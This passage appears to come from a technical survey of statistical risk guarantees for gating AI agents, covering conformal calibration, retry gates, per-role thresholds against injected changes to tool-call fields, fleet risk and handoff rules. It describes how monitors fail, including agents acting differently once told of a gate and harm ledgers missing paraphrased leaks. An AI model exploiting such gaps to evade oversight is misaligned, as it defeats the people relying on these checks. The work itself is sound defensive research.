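The gate calibrated on steps scored only the proposed action, while the other gates also used earlier steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the calibration target. But in the three cases without improvement, better information would probably have made little difference, because the budget was loose enough to allow nearly all the harm.

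### When the guarantee fails

When there are few calibration runs, a strict budget allows very few losses. With 199 runs, for example, a 1% target allows only one. The threshold also varies with the calibration sample. At the 5% budget, G-CARB's threshold for Qwen2.5 ranged from 0.44 to 0.72 over the 200 splits, even though each split had 492 calibration runs.

Changing the agent or its tasks can break exchangeability. In Opoku and Banahene's test with the harder second half, a fixed run-level threshold had a loss of 22.9% against a target of 8%. When Li moved calibrated classifiers from one network's traffic to another's, the answer sets never contained the true label, although the classifiers' top answers were still right in up to 78% of cases. At least 96% of the sets were empty, so an operator could have noticed the problem without labels.

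Reweighting old runs to resemble a new agent's is unreliable when the runs have many steps. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) explains that a new policy for choosing actions also changes which situations arise later, and that the usual correction multiplies together a ratio of probabilities for each step. If a new agent is 10% more likely than the old one to take each action in a 50-step log, that run gets a weight of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and a few such runs can dominate the calibration set.

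Retries, which Claude Code and Codex both allow, cause a different problem, because a log recorded without a gate doesn't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AGENT-RISK* with an agent that runs commands in a sandbox. They couldn't decide from 7,200 logged runs alone whether either of two retry gates was acceptable. They then restored the sandbox to its state just before each refusal and reran only the runs that the gate would have blocked. This led to the same decisions as live tests of both gates, with half as many agent calls.

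Even a gate that only stops the run can change the agent's behaviour if the agent knows about it. When Zhao and colleagues announced a gate in the agent's prompt, the replay no longer predicted the live results. They recommend recording runs under the most permissive gate that is safe and using those logs to evaluate stricter ones, because logs from a strict gate don't contain the steps a looser one would have allowed.

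The log must also record when each harmful event happened. If it records only that a run contained harm, an evaluator can't tell whether stopping at step 2 would have come before or after the harm. Without these times, the highest level of harm that Zhao and colleagues had to allow for rose by a factor of up to 2.5.

The guarantee covers only the events recorded in the ledger. Yu and colleagues' ledger detects some leaks by searching for exact copies of a marker planted in private data, so it can miss a paraphrase, and nobody has independently checked its labels. Calibration counts a missed event as zero loss. If a ledger missed half of the harmful runs, regardless of how the gate scored them, nine recorded losses in 199 runs would mean about 18 harmful runs. A 5% limit on recorded harm would then allow harm in about 10% of runs.

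## What the guarantee averages over

With 199 labelled runs and a 5% target, conformal risk control allows up to nine harmful runs in the sample. The 5% guarantee is an average over the next run and all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Other methods apply the 5% to one chosen threshold, to a deployment's long-run failure rate, or to its failure rate at every moment. Each of these rates is also an average over tasks, which can hide frequent failures on long runs or in rare, dangerous actions.

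### Four kinds of guarantee

Let α be the target and δ a small probability that the guarantee fails.

| Guarantee | What stays below the target | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Expected loss on the next run, averaged over calibration sets | An unlucky calibration set gives a threshold with a risk above α |
| Fixed-threshold | Expected loss of the chosen threshold, with probability at least 1 − δ | Repeated recalibration gives the guarantee more chances to fail |
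| Long-run | Failure rate of one deployment, as the number of runs grows without limit | Failures can cluster |
| Anytime | Failure rate of one deployment at every moment, apart from a shrinking margin, with probability at least 1 − δ | The margin is wide at the start |

When a guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, the risk can exceed the target for the set actually drawn. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) reports a 48% chance that a set of 500 calibration cases puts the true error rate above a 10% target. In the example with 199 runs, the chance of exceeding 5% is 46%, if the runs are independent and the gate's scores have no ties. A vendor that calibrated separately for 100 customers could expect about 46 of them to have a run risk above 5%. A fixed-threshold guarantee with 90% confidence would allow only five harmful runs in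 the sample instead of nine.

Long-run guarantees have a different weakness. Suppose an agent fails in 10 of its first 20 runs and then in 1 of every 25.

| Runs so far | Failures so far | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 120 | 14 | 11.7% |
| 520 | 30 | 5.8% |
| 1,020 | 50 | 4.9% |
| 10,020 | 410 | 4.1% |

A deployment whose failure rate approaches 4% meets a 5% long-run target even if its rate was above 5% for most of the first 900 runs. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, gives a long-run guarantee by tightening its threshold after errors and loosening it otherwise.

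### Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo designed their method, Conformal Selective Acting, for users who need a guarantee that holds before the long run. Their main example is a hospital that runs its own language model and updates it every week. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check for errors such as wrong dosages. This limit applies to this hospital's answers at all times, so a guarantee about the average over many hospitals or over the long run wouldn't be enough.

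The method tests a grid of 15 confidence thresholds in parallel. For output t and threshold q, it computes the increment

Xₜ(q) = Aₜ(q) × (lossₜ − α),

where Aₜ(q) is 1 if threshold q would release the output and 0 if not. At α = 5%, the increment is −0.05 for a released answer that passes the check and 0.95 for one that fails. As with single decisions, a threshold is safe if its expected increment is zero or less.

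Each threshold has an evidence process, a number that starts at 1 and changes after every output:

Eₜ(q) = Eₜ₋₁(q) × (1 − b × Xₜ(q)).

The method fixes the bet b before it learns the result. With b = 0.5, each released pass multiplies the evidence by 1.025, and each released failure multiplies it by 0.525. The average factor is exactly 1 if 5% of released answers fail, and lower at higher failure rates. Ville's inequality therefore applies, as it does to the stake in ToolChain-CRC's alarm. The evidence for an unsafe threshold has at most a 1/300 chance of ever reaching 300.

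With δ = 10%, the method certifies a threshold once its evidence reaches 300. The chance of certifying any unsafe threshold on the grid is then at most 15/300, or 5%. The system uses the most permissive certified threshold and withholds everything until it has one.

Certification can be slow. With the bet fixed at 0.5, it takes 231 passes in a row, and each failure cancels the evidence from about 26 passes. A threshold with a true failure rate of 2% would need about 500 outputs on average. (The actual method adjusts its bet to the results so far.)

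The guarantee for the deployed system is that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ and at every moment,

selective risk so far ≤ α + margin,

where the margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N and N is the number of outputs released so far. With δ = 10%, the constants in Khosravi and Huo's proof give a margin of about 39 percentage points after 20 releases, 8 after 500 and 2 after 10,000. At a 5% target, the bound therefore excludes ten failures in the first 20 releases but allows eight. A hospital that must stay below 5% would have to set a lower target, and even then the bound would give it little protection in the first days.

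The model can keep learning while it is in use because the method doesn't require exchangeability. However, each update must use only earlier results, and stricter thresholds must never have a higher failure rate. The second condition can fail, as it does in the ten-case table for single decisions, so Khosravi and Huo adjust the scores on held-out data to make it hold. A certified threshold must also remain safe. If the model may get worse, a variant discards all certifications at scheduled times, and recertifying takes about 100 to 400 outputs each time.

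They tested the method on question answering, with targets between 5% and 40%.

| Test | Streams | Recorded violations | Share of outputs released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight benchmarks | 480 | 0 | 52.7% on average at the main targets |
| Five tests with models that trained between rounds | 100 | 0 | Over 50% in each test at the main targets |
| Sixteen orderings designed to be difficult | 160 | 0 | None in nine of the 16 |

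These results don't test the early cluster of failures that motivates the method, because Khosravi and Huo counted violations only after the first 500 releases. The 480 streams also repeated the same questions 30 times in shuffled order. In a test on mathematics problems with a 40% target, the failure rate reached 57.7% after the first 500 releases, but they recorded no violation because they counted only rates above the target plus a margin. The constants in their proof would allow a margin of only about 8 percentage points at that stage, so they apparently used a larger one in the test.

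### From released outputs to agent runs

Conformal Selective Acting assumes that a withheld output does no harm. If only finished runs counted as released, the method would leave out any harm done before the gate stopped a run.

A developer could instead count every run that starts and replace the increment with

stopped-prefix loss − α.

The method would then limit the share of all runs that contain harm. However, a gate that stopped every run at its first step would look perfectly safe, so the developer would also need to report run coverage.

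The method also needs to know how each output would have turned out at more permissive thresholds, so the checker examines withheld outputs too. This works for a withheld answer, which already exists in full, but a stopped run has no ending to check. The developer would have to let the agent finish in a sandbox or accept that the gate can never become more permissive.

Checking whole runs takes a lot of work, and harm may take days to appear. Khosravi and Huo allow late verdicts, as long as updates use only outputs whose verdicts have arrived. They also describe a version that checks a random sample of outputs. In a test on 200 mathematics problems, checking 10% of outputs delayed the first certification from round 70 to round 705 on average. The number of streams with a violation rose from one to six out of 20.

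A guarantee can also be anytime-valid within a single run, meaning it holds at every step. *E-valuator* (2025) scores an agent's run after each step and divides the likelihood of the scores so far in a failing run by their likelihood in a successful run. It raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α, so at most a fraction α of successful runs ever trigger a false alarm, whatever their length. The guarantee does not limit how many failures are missed. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that the guarantee is weaker when the ratio is estimated from data, because it then holds only with high probability over the calibration sample.

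### Recalibrating as labelled runs accumulate

Hultberg and colleagues study a developer who recalibrates whenever new labelled cases arrive. A fixed-threshold guarantee with 90% confidence covers one recalibration, but the chance that at least one threshold is too permissive grows with each recalibration. They prove that, with the usual safety margins, the risk will almost surely exceed the target repeatedly as data accumulate.

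Their method chooses the most permissive threshold whose average loss on n calibration cases is at most α − γₙ. The margin γₙ shrinks in proportion to √(log log n / n), slightly more slowly than the usual 1/√n, and they prove that no faster-shrinking margin would work. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold in the sequence has an expected loss of at most α.

The table shows the cost of this protection at a 5% target, with 90% confidence in the second and third rows.

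| Guarantee | Runs needed before the gate can accept anything | Losses allowed in 199 runs | Losses allowed in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 19 | 9 | 49 |
| Fixed-threshold | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| Valid through every recalibration | 111 | 1 | 26 |

This method is easier to apply to agents than Conformal Selective Acting because it accepts any bounded, monotone loss. Stopped-prefix loss qualifies, so a whole run can serve as one case without further changes. But the method assumes that runs are independent draws from one population, which excludes an agent that learns from its work. If the population changes, the developer must know how much more or less likely each case has become.

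It also limits the expected loss at each threshold, whereas Conformal Selective Acting limits the failures that actually occur in one deployment. An agent with a true failure risk of 5% per run can still fail three times in its first ten runs. Hultberg and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data and image classification, so its performance on agents is unknown.

### Long runs among short ones

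Suppose 90% of an agent's tasks take about ten steps and 10% take about 200. The agent does harm in 2% of the short runs and 32% of the long ones. Overall run risk is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%,

so the agent meets a 5% target under any of the four guarantees if the mix of tasks stays the same. A user who delegates only long tasks faces a risk of 32%. If long tasks grow to 30% of the total, overall risk rises to 11%, even though the agent is no worse at either kind.

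Reporting run risk separately by length would reveal this, but the developer should group tasks by expected length. A gate that stops a 200-step task at step 15 turns it into a short run, so grouping by actual length would mix interrupted long tasks with easy short ones. The agent's confidence may not be a good substitute for this breakdown. In tests with up to 50 steps per run, Lin and colleagues found that the agent's confidence didn't consistently do better than a baseline that used only the step number.

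### Rare fields in a tool call

The stakes can also differ between fields of a single tool call. In a payment, an attacker who changes the account number does far more damage than one who changes the message. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* sorts the fields of tool calls into roles, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command and content. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes and the gate lets the call through.

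If a role makes up a share p of all fields, an overall violation rate of α allows a rate of up to α/p in that role. Target fields made up about 12% of the fields in the paper's data, so a 1% overall limit allows violations in up to about 8% of them. To guarantee a violation rate of at most 1% for target fields, a gate calibrated only on totals would have to keep the overall rate below 0.12%.

A better threshold can't solve this if the calibration data contain only totals. Suppose two sets of 1,000 fields each have 120 target fields and ten violations. All ten violations are in message texts in one set and in target fields in the other, which gives the second set a violation rate of 8.3% among target fields. If the gate's scores and the totals are the same for both sets, the gate will treat them identically.

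The paper's solution is to calibrate a separate threshold for each role, using conformal risk control. With a 1% budget for target fields, the violation rate for those fields was 0% to 0.3% across six language models. Four methods that calibrated a single threshold for all fields had rates of up to 21.2%.

The extra safety had a large downside. The table compares the separate thresholds with a single one, using a score that would be available in practice.

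| | No defence | One threshold | Threshold per role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that changed a high-risk field | 39.7% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless fields blocked or changed | 0% | 16.4% | 30.6% |
| Tasks completed, rejecting flagged calls | 35.1% | 27.4% | 9.9% |
| Tasks completed, restoring trusted values | 35.1% | 35.0% | 25.2% |

Part of the difference comes from the budgets, which were 10% for the single threshold and 1% or 2% for the high-risk roles. The completion rates are estimates from recorded runs, in which the agent couldn't respond to a block.

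Even a budget for one role averages over attacked and untouched fields. In these benchmarks, attacks affected about 85% to 94% of target fields. If attacks affected only 1% of target fields in real use, a gate could let every attack through and still meet a 1% budget. The paper therefore also describes calibrating on attacked fields alone, which limits the share of attacks that succeed, however common attacks are.

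### Failures across a fleet

A run risk of 1% may be acceptable to someone who delegates a few tasks a week. A company that starts 10,000 runs a day should expect 100 failures a day on average. This average doesn't depend on whether the failures are related, but their timing does. If runs fail independently, most days will have between 80 and 120 failures. If all failures come from a shared cause, such as a faulty tool update, the company could have 99 days without any and then 10,000 in one day.

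To expect only one failure a day, the company would need a run risk of 0.01%. Guaranteeing that level on average requires at least 9,999 calibration runs, and 95% confidence that a fixed gate meets it requires 29,956 test runs without a failure. The company would generate that many runs in three days, but someone would have to check them all for harm.

### Sample sizes for separate groups

A developer who wants a guarantee for each task length, field role or customer needs enough labelled cases in every group. The table gives the minimum number of cases per group, assuming the gate allows no failures in the sample.

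| Risk limit | Average guarantee | 95% confidence for one group | 95% confidence for ten groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 104 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 5,296 |

With a 1% limit, each group needs at least 528 cases, so ten groups need at least 5,280. If one group accounts for only 2% of tasks, a random sample would need about 26,400 cases to include 528 from that group, so sampling each group separately takes fewer cases. Estimating a failure rate takes more data than showing that it is below a loose limit. If a group's true run risk is 5%, estimating it to within two percentage points takes about 460 runs.

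Basu (2026) ran into this problem in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, with a classifier that sorts requests to a personal assistant into eight types. With 549 calibration cases and a 10% limit on accepted loss, the best methods could guarantee the limit overall while accepting at least 94% of requests. Only the largest type, with 167 cases, had enough data for its own guarantee. The other seven had 32 to 78 cases each, fewer than the roughly 120 that Basu recommends based on a general-purpose inequality. The exact binomial bound needs only 22 cases at the same 90% confidence if none is an accepted error, so some of the smaller types might have qualified with it.

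*Beyond Aggregate Risk* had too few credential fields to give them a separate guarantee. Each calibration set had at most 22, and all six models together had about 91, but a 1% limit with 95% confidence needs about 300. The paper therefore calibrates credentials together with targets and commands. The combined group meets the 1% limit, but credentials alone may not, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. If credentials make up 5% of the group, up to 20% of them could have violations while the group stays within its limit.

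## Comparing guarantees by what they let a user decide

Users making different decisions need different risk figures, even if they fear the same harm. An employee may be delegating one task, a manager may be deciding which tools an agent can use without approval, and a company may be comparing two agents for a year's work. The table compares five possible aims for a guarantee.

| Aim | Decision it helps with | Best case for it | Main weakness |
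|---|---|---|---|
| Low harm per step | Which actions may the agent take alone? | 1,000 runs of 20 steps supply 20,000 labelled steps, and each failure points to a particular action | Extra harmless steps lower the figure |
| Low run risk | Should I delegate this task? | It counts harm that several steps cause together | Shorter runs lower the figure |
| Low risk per unit of work or time | Which agent should process this year's invoices? | It allows comparison between agents that divide work differently | Someone has to define the unit |
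| Low expected cost, weighted by severity | Is the agent worth its price? | It puts a typo and a lost payment on one scale | Many small harms can equal one disaster |
| High chance of never having a catastrophe | Should the agent have this power at all? | It suits harm that nobody can repair | Any constant risk brings the chance close to zero eventually |

Harm per step is most useful while a developer is improving the agent. If 30 of the agent's 40 harmful actions were emails, the developer knows which tool to restrict. Run risk is closer to what the person delegating a task wants to know, but it depends on where a run ends.

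### Where a run ends

Suppose three agents do the same task. Agent A does it in one run of 20 steps. Agent B splits it into four runs of five steps, perhaps because its developer starts new sessions to keep the model's context short. Agent C does it in one run of 80 steps, many of them unnecessary lookups. Each step has the same chance of doing harm, independently of the others.

| Agent | Harm per step | Run risk | Risk for the whole task |
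|---|---|---|---|
| A: one run of 20 steps | 0.2% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| B: four runs of 5 steps | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| C: one run of 80 steps | 0.1% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

Each agent is safest by one of the three measures. A company with a 3% limit on run risk would accept B and reject A, although B would do harm in about 95 of 1,000 tasks and A in about 39. Splitting the work into separate runs can also hide harm that comes from a combination of actions, if the harm ledger resets with each run.

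Counting all the work on one request as a single run would show B's true risk of 9.5%. But requests vary in size too. The same 200 invoices can arrive as one request or as 200. To compare agents fairly, a company has to fix the amount of work in advance, for example 1,000 invoices, and measure the harm each agent does while completing it.

### Exposure units in functional safety

Engineers who design industrial safety systems have long had a way to choose such a unit. Their main international standard, IEC 61508, rates some systems by failures per demand and others by failures per hour. A demand is an event that requires the system to act, such as a dangerous rise in pressure.

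Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, explain why the right reliability measure depends on how often a system must act. An emergency shutdown system may be needed less than once a year, and a hidden fault does no harm until then, so the relevant measure is the probability that the system fails when needed. Railway signals work constantly, and a fault can lead directly to an accident, so the relevant measure is how often faults occur. IEC's definition in *mode of operation (SIL)* (2025) classifies a system by how often its intended use will place demands on it, so the supplier can't pick whichever measure makes the product look better.

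For systems with rare demands, one formula connects the two kinds of rating:

hazardous events per year = probability of failure per demand × demands per year.

A gate on an agent resembles a shutdown system, with each harmful proposal being a demand that the gate must respond to. If the gate misses 10% of harmful proposals, a team whose agent makes one a month can expect about one harmful action every ten months, while a team whose agent makes 50 a month can expect five every month.

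The choice of unit can change the requirement. In *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) use the example of a valve that must open when pressure builds up in a gas flare system. They allow it to fail when needed about once in 100 years, because a mechanical backup covers most failures. Safety integrity levels run from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

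| Demands per year | Highest allowed failure probability per demand | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 2 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 20 | 0.05% | 3 |

One failure in 100 years is about 1.1 failures per million hours, which falls in level 1 of their per-hour scale however often demands occur. The same valve could therefore need level 1, 2 or 3. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, permits both measures for systems with more than one demand a year and gives no guidance on choosing between them. Lundteigen and Rausand also question why the border should lie at one demand a year. Functional safety is therefore a good precedent for declaring the unit, but it doesn't show which unit is right for an agent.

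Aviation measures the risk of failure per flight hour, and the US regulator's guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), includes a method for calculating the average. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* explains that the method divides the average risk per flight by the average flight length, and that the result for a catastrophic failure must be below one in a billion. A manufacturer therefore can't lower the result by assuming shorter flights with proportionally less risk in each.

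Hours are a less suitable unit for agents. If an agent processes invoices twice as fast with the same risk per invoice, the harm per hour doubles. For work that mixes different kinds of tasks, a better unit might be the time a person would need to do it. METR already measures task length this way, although its estimates are uncertain.

### Weighing harms by severity

The figures for agents A, B and C treat a misspelt name and a deleted database as equal failures, whereas expected cost takes into account how much each failure loses. If an agent saves $20 per task and 1% of tasks end in a $500 loss, the expected loss is $5 per task and the agent is worth using. If the loss is $5,000 instead, the expected loss is $50 per task, which is more than the agent saves.

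Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, apply this idea to harms without an obvious price. A language model judges whether the agent violated any constraint during a task, such as a ban on exposing personal data. The worst violation in the task gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and

risk = probability of a violation × average weight when there is one.

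An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks and an agent with severe ones in 1% both have a risk of 1%, because a severe violation counts four times as much as a minor one. Four times is far too little if "severe" includes deleting a company's records. Rabanser and colleagues also report the frequency and severity of violations separately, which would distinguish these agents. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

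Severity weights can also set a limit on a live agent. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposed governance framework for military agents, gives every tool call an irreversibility score, from 0 for a read-only query to 1 for an action such as authorising a weapons release. The agent adds up the scores of its executed actions and must pause for a person's approval once the total reaches a limit. An auditor could check this sum from the log. However, the formula counts an action only after the agent executes it, so a single action scored 1 could overshoot a limit of 0.5. The framework also requires the agent to display its planned actions and their projected total, but this helps only if the operator notices the overshoot in time.

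### The chance of never having a catastrophe

For irreparable harm, the owner of an agent may want to know the chance that it never happens at all. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make this the objective of a learning problem. In each round, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise

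μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

which, by the chain rule, is its chance of getting through all T rounds.

The product does not depend on how the steps are divided into runs. If every harmful step were a catastrophe, agent A would have a 1.8% chance of completing 100 tasks without one, and agent B would have a 0.004% chance.

A low average risk per round is not enough, because even 0.1% per round leaves only a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds safely. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total risk to approach the mentor's, whereas most learning theory only requires the average loss per round to shrink.

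Calibration alone can't easily reach such levels. With the union bound and conformal risk control, keeping the chance of catastrophe below 5% over 10,000 tasks would take at least 199,999 calibration runs. An agent could instead ask a mentor for help. But Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

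The proof relies on many small risks adding up to a large one. Suppose the inputs fall into 10,000 equally common groups. In each group, one of two actions is safe and the other has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and the mentor's answer in one group reveals nothing about the rest. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most 1,000 groups. Over a million rounds, it has to guess about 900,000 times and is wrong about half the time. Its expected number of catastrophes is then 450,000/40,000, or about 11, and its chance of avoiding them all is about 0.001%.

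They also give an algorithm that works under stronger assumptions. It learns the mentor's behaviour and asks the mentor at random times, as well as whenever the current input is too different from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the agent asks approaches zero, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

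The result needs a mentor who is available in every round, and it is only as good as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor is almost always safe. The paid testers in Anthropic's study would not qualify, because they let most of the dangerous commands through. The agent must also know a set of policies that includes the mentor's policy and is simple enough to learn. Finally, an action the mentor takes in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. This assumption is harder to meet for combination harms, unless the measure of similarity accounts for where data came from.

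The proven rates are also slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on questions over a million rounds is 10% of the rounds if one number describes each input, and 72% if ten numbers do. Describing a language agent's situation takes far more than ten numbers, so the theorem gives no practical limit on how often such an agent asks questions.

An agent that only has to avoid catastrophe could succeed without achieving anything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward in an environment where some actions are irreversible. Under similar assumptions, the average shortfall in reward and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both shrink towards zero.

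### Risk as a trigger for intervention

A developer who has chosen a risk measure may use it to decide when a person or a stronger model should take over. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) argues that failure risk is the wrong trigger. It describes two runs with the same risk score, 0.82. A handoff would rescue one, while the other will fail whoever takes over. It makes sense to hand over the first and abandon the second, but no rule based only on the score can do both.

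Their alternative is the intervention advantage. For an intervention i after history h, it is

E[utility if i happens now] − E[utility if the agent continues],

with all costs included. Lin and colleagues adopt the same criterion and point out that opening the wrong file is easy to reverse, whereas an email to the wrong recipient may not be, even if both histories have the same risk of failure.

To measure the advantage, Zhang and colleagues replayed simulated household tasks from ALFWorld to a chosen point, then tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Among points with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best at 46% and quitting at 48%. They then trained two otherwise identical controllers, one to predict failure and the other to predict the utility of a handoff. Compared with the best choice at each point, the first lost an average of 0.513 in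 utility and the second lost 0.094. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its lost utility unchanged, because the cases stayed in the same order.

In a live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over after each handoff.

| Controller | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered by failure risk | 48% | 37% |
| Trained on the results of interventions | 35% | 45% |
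| Always hands over | 100% | 40% |

The base agents were small models, and a failed task reduced utility by as much as a completed task increased it. With this scoring, the best controller scored only 0.03 more than quitting every task at the start. In the offline tests, gains were much smaller on two question-answering benchmarks, where the intervention was only a second attempt by the same model.

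An intervention can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write the change in the success rate as

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

where p is the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. Intervention helps only if p exceeds d/(r + d). In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so at least 82% of runs had to be failing already. The actual figure was 89%, and the best significant gain on the full benchmark was 2.8 percentage points. If half the runs had been failing, the same rates would have lowered success by 22 points. On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, interventions lowered one model's success rate from 64% to at most 38.5%, although the monitor that triggered them was good at predicting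 failure.

Uncertainty is not a reliable guide to when to intervene either. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tried four kinds of correction at every step except the last in each of 1,864 runs, producing about 82,000 continuations. On their main benchmark, no uncertainty score came close to ranking the steps of failed runs by how much correcting them helped. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that waiting for the agent to finish and restarting runs with low final confidence gave higher accuracy than intervening midway, using a similar number of steps. This approach suits runs that produce only an answer.

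### An example in which the two rules disagree

Suppose a company's agent books business trips. A failed booking costs $500, and handing a run to an employee costs $20. Under the risk rule, the agent hands over the run whenever its chance of failure exceeds 20%. Under the advantage rule, it hands over the run whenever the expected saving from doing so exceeds $20.

| | Faulty airline website | Unusual visa rules |
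|---|---|---|
| Agent's chance of failure | 30% | 10% |
| Employee's chance of failure | 29% | 1% |
| Expected saving from a handoff | $5 | $45 |
| Risk rule | Hand over | Continue |
| Advantage rule | Continue | Hand over |

The employee can do little about a faulty website but knows the visa rules well. With 1,000 runs of each kind, the results are:

| | Risk rule | Advantage rule |
|---|---|---|
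| Runs handed over | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures by the agent | 100 | 300 |
| Failures by the employee | 290 | 10 |
| All failures | 390 | 310 |
| Selective run risk | 10% | 30% |

The advantage rule prevents 80 more failures than the risk rule with the same number of handoffs. Yet it would exceed a 20% limit on selective run risk, partly because that measure excludes what happens after a handoff and so treats every handoff as harmless. If the company also counted the employee's failures, the overall failure rate would be 19.5% under the risk rule and 15.5% under the advantage rule.

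### The case for a limit that an auditor can check

The advantage rule depends on the employee's 1% failure rate with unusual visa rules. A company that has always used the risk rule has no record of that rate, because the agent never handed those runs to the employee. If the true rate is 9%, both rules lead to 390 failures, and if it is higher, the advantage rule leads to more failures than the risk rule. The agent's 10% failure rate is in the company's records, and an auditor can check it by counting.

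The main argument for a risk limit is that it needs no estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary logs contain only the outcome of the action taken, so they had to replay runs. Replaying is possible in a simulated household but not with real customers and payments. The company could instead hand over a random sample of the visa runs, but it would have to repeat the test whenever the agent or the employees changed. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), which covers nine benchmarks and four models, found that the same added skill could be worth 66 points in one setting and two in another.

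A limit on run risk also doesn't require a price for each failure. If a failed booking cost $5,000 instead of $500, the expected saving with the faulty website would be $50, and under the advantage rule the agent would hand over those runs too. A company that leaves out the costs to other people could therefore justify letting its agent continue. Under a risk limit, the company still has to decide what counts as harm, but an auditor can apply that definition without knowing the company's price for each harm.

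Li and colleagues' monitor learns to estimate how much a correction at each step would improve the result, and it intervenes only if the estimate exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold to limit the share of successful runs that the monitor disturbs, which can be counted. Across 12 combinations of benchmark, model and timing, this method raised scores by 7.8 points on average, and a tight limit worked better than correcting more runs. The limit applies to unnecessary corrections but not to harm by the agent, so a user who needs a bound on run risk would have to add one.
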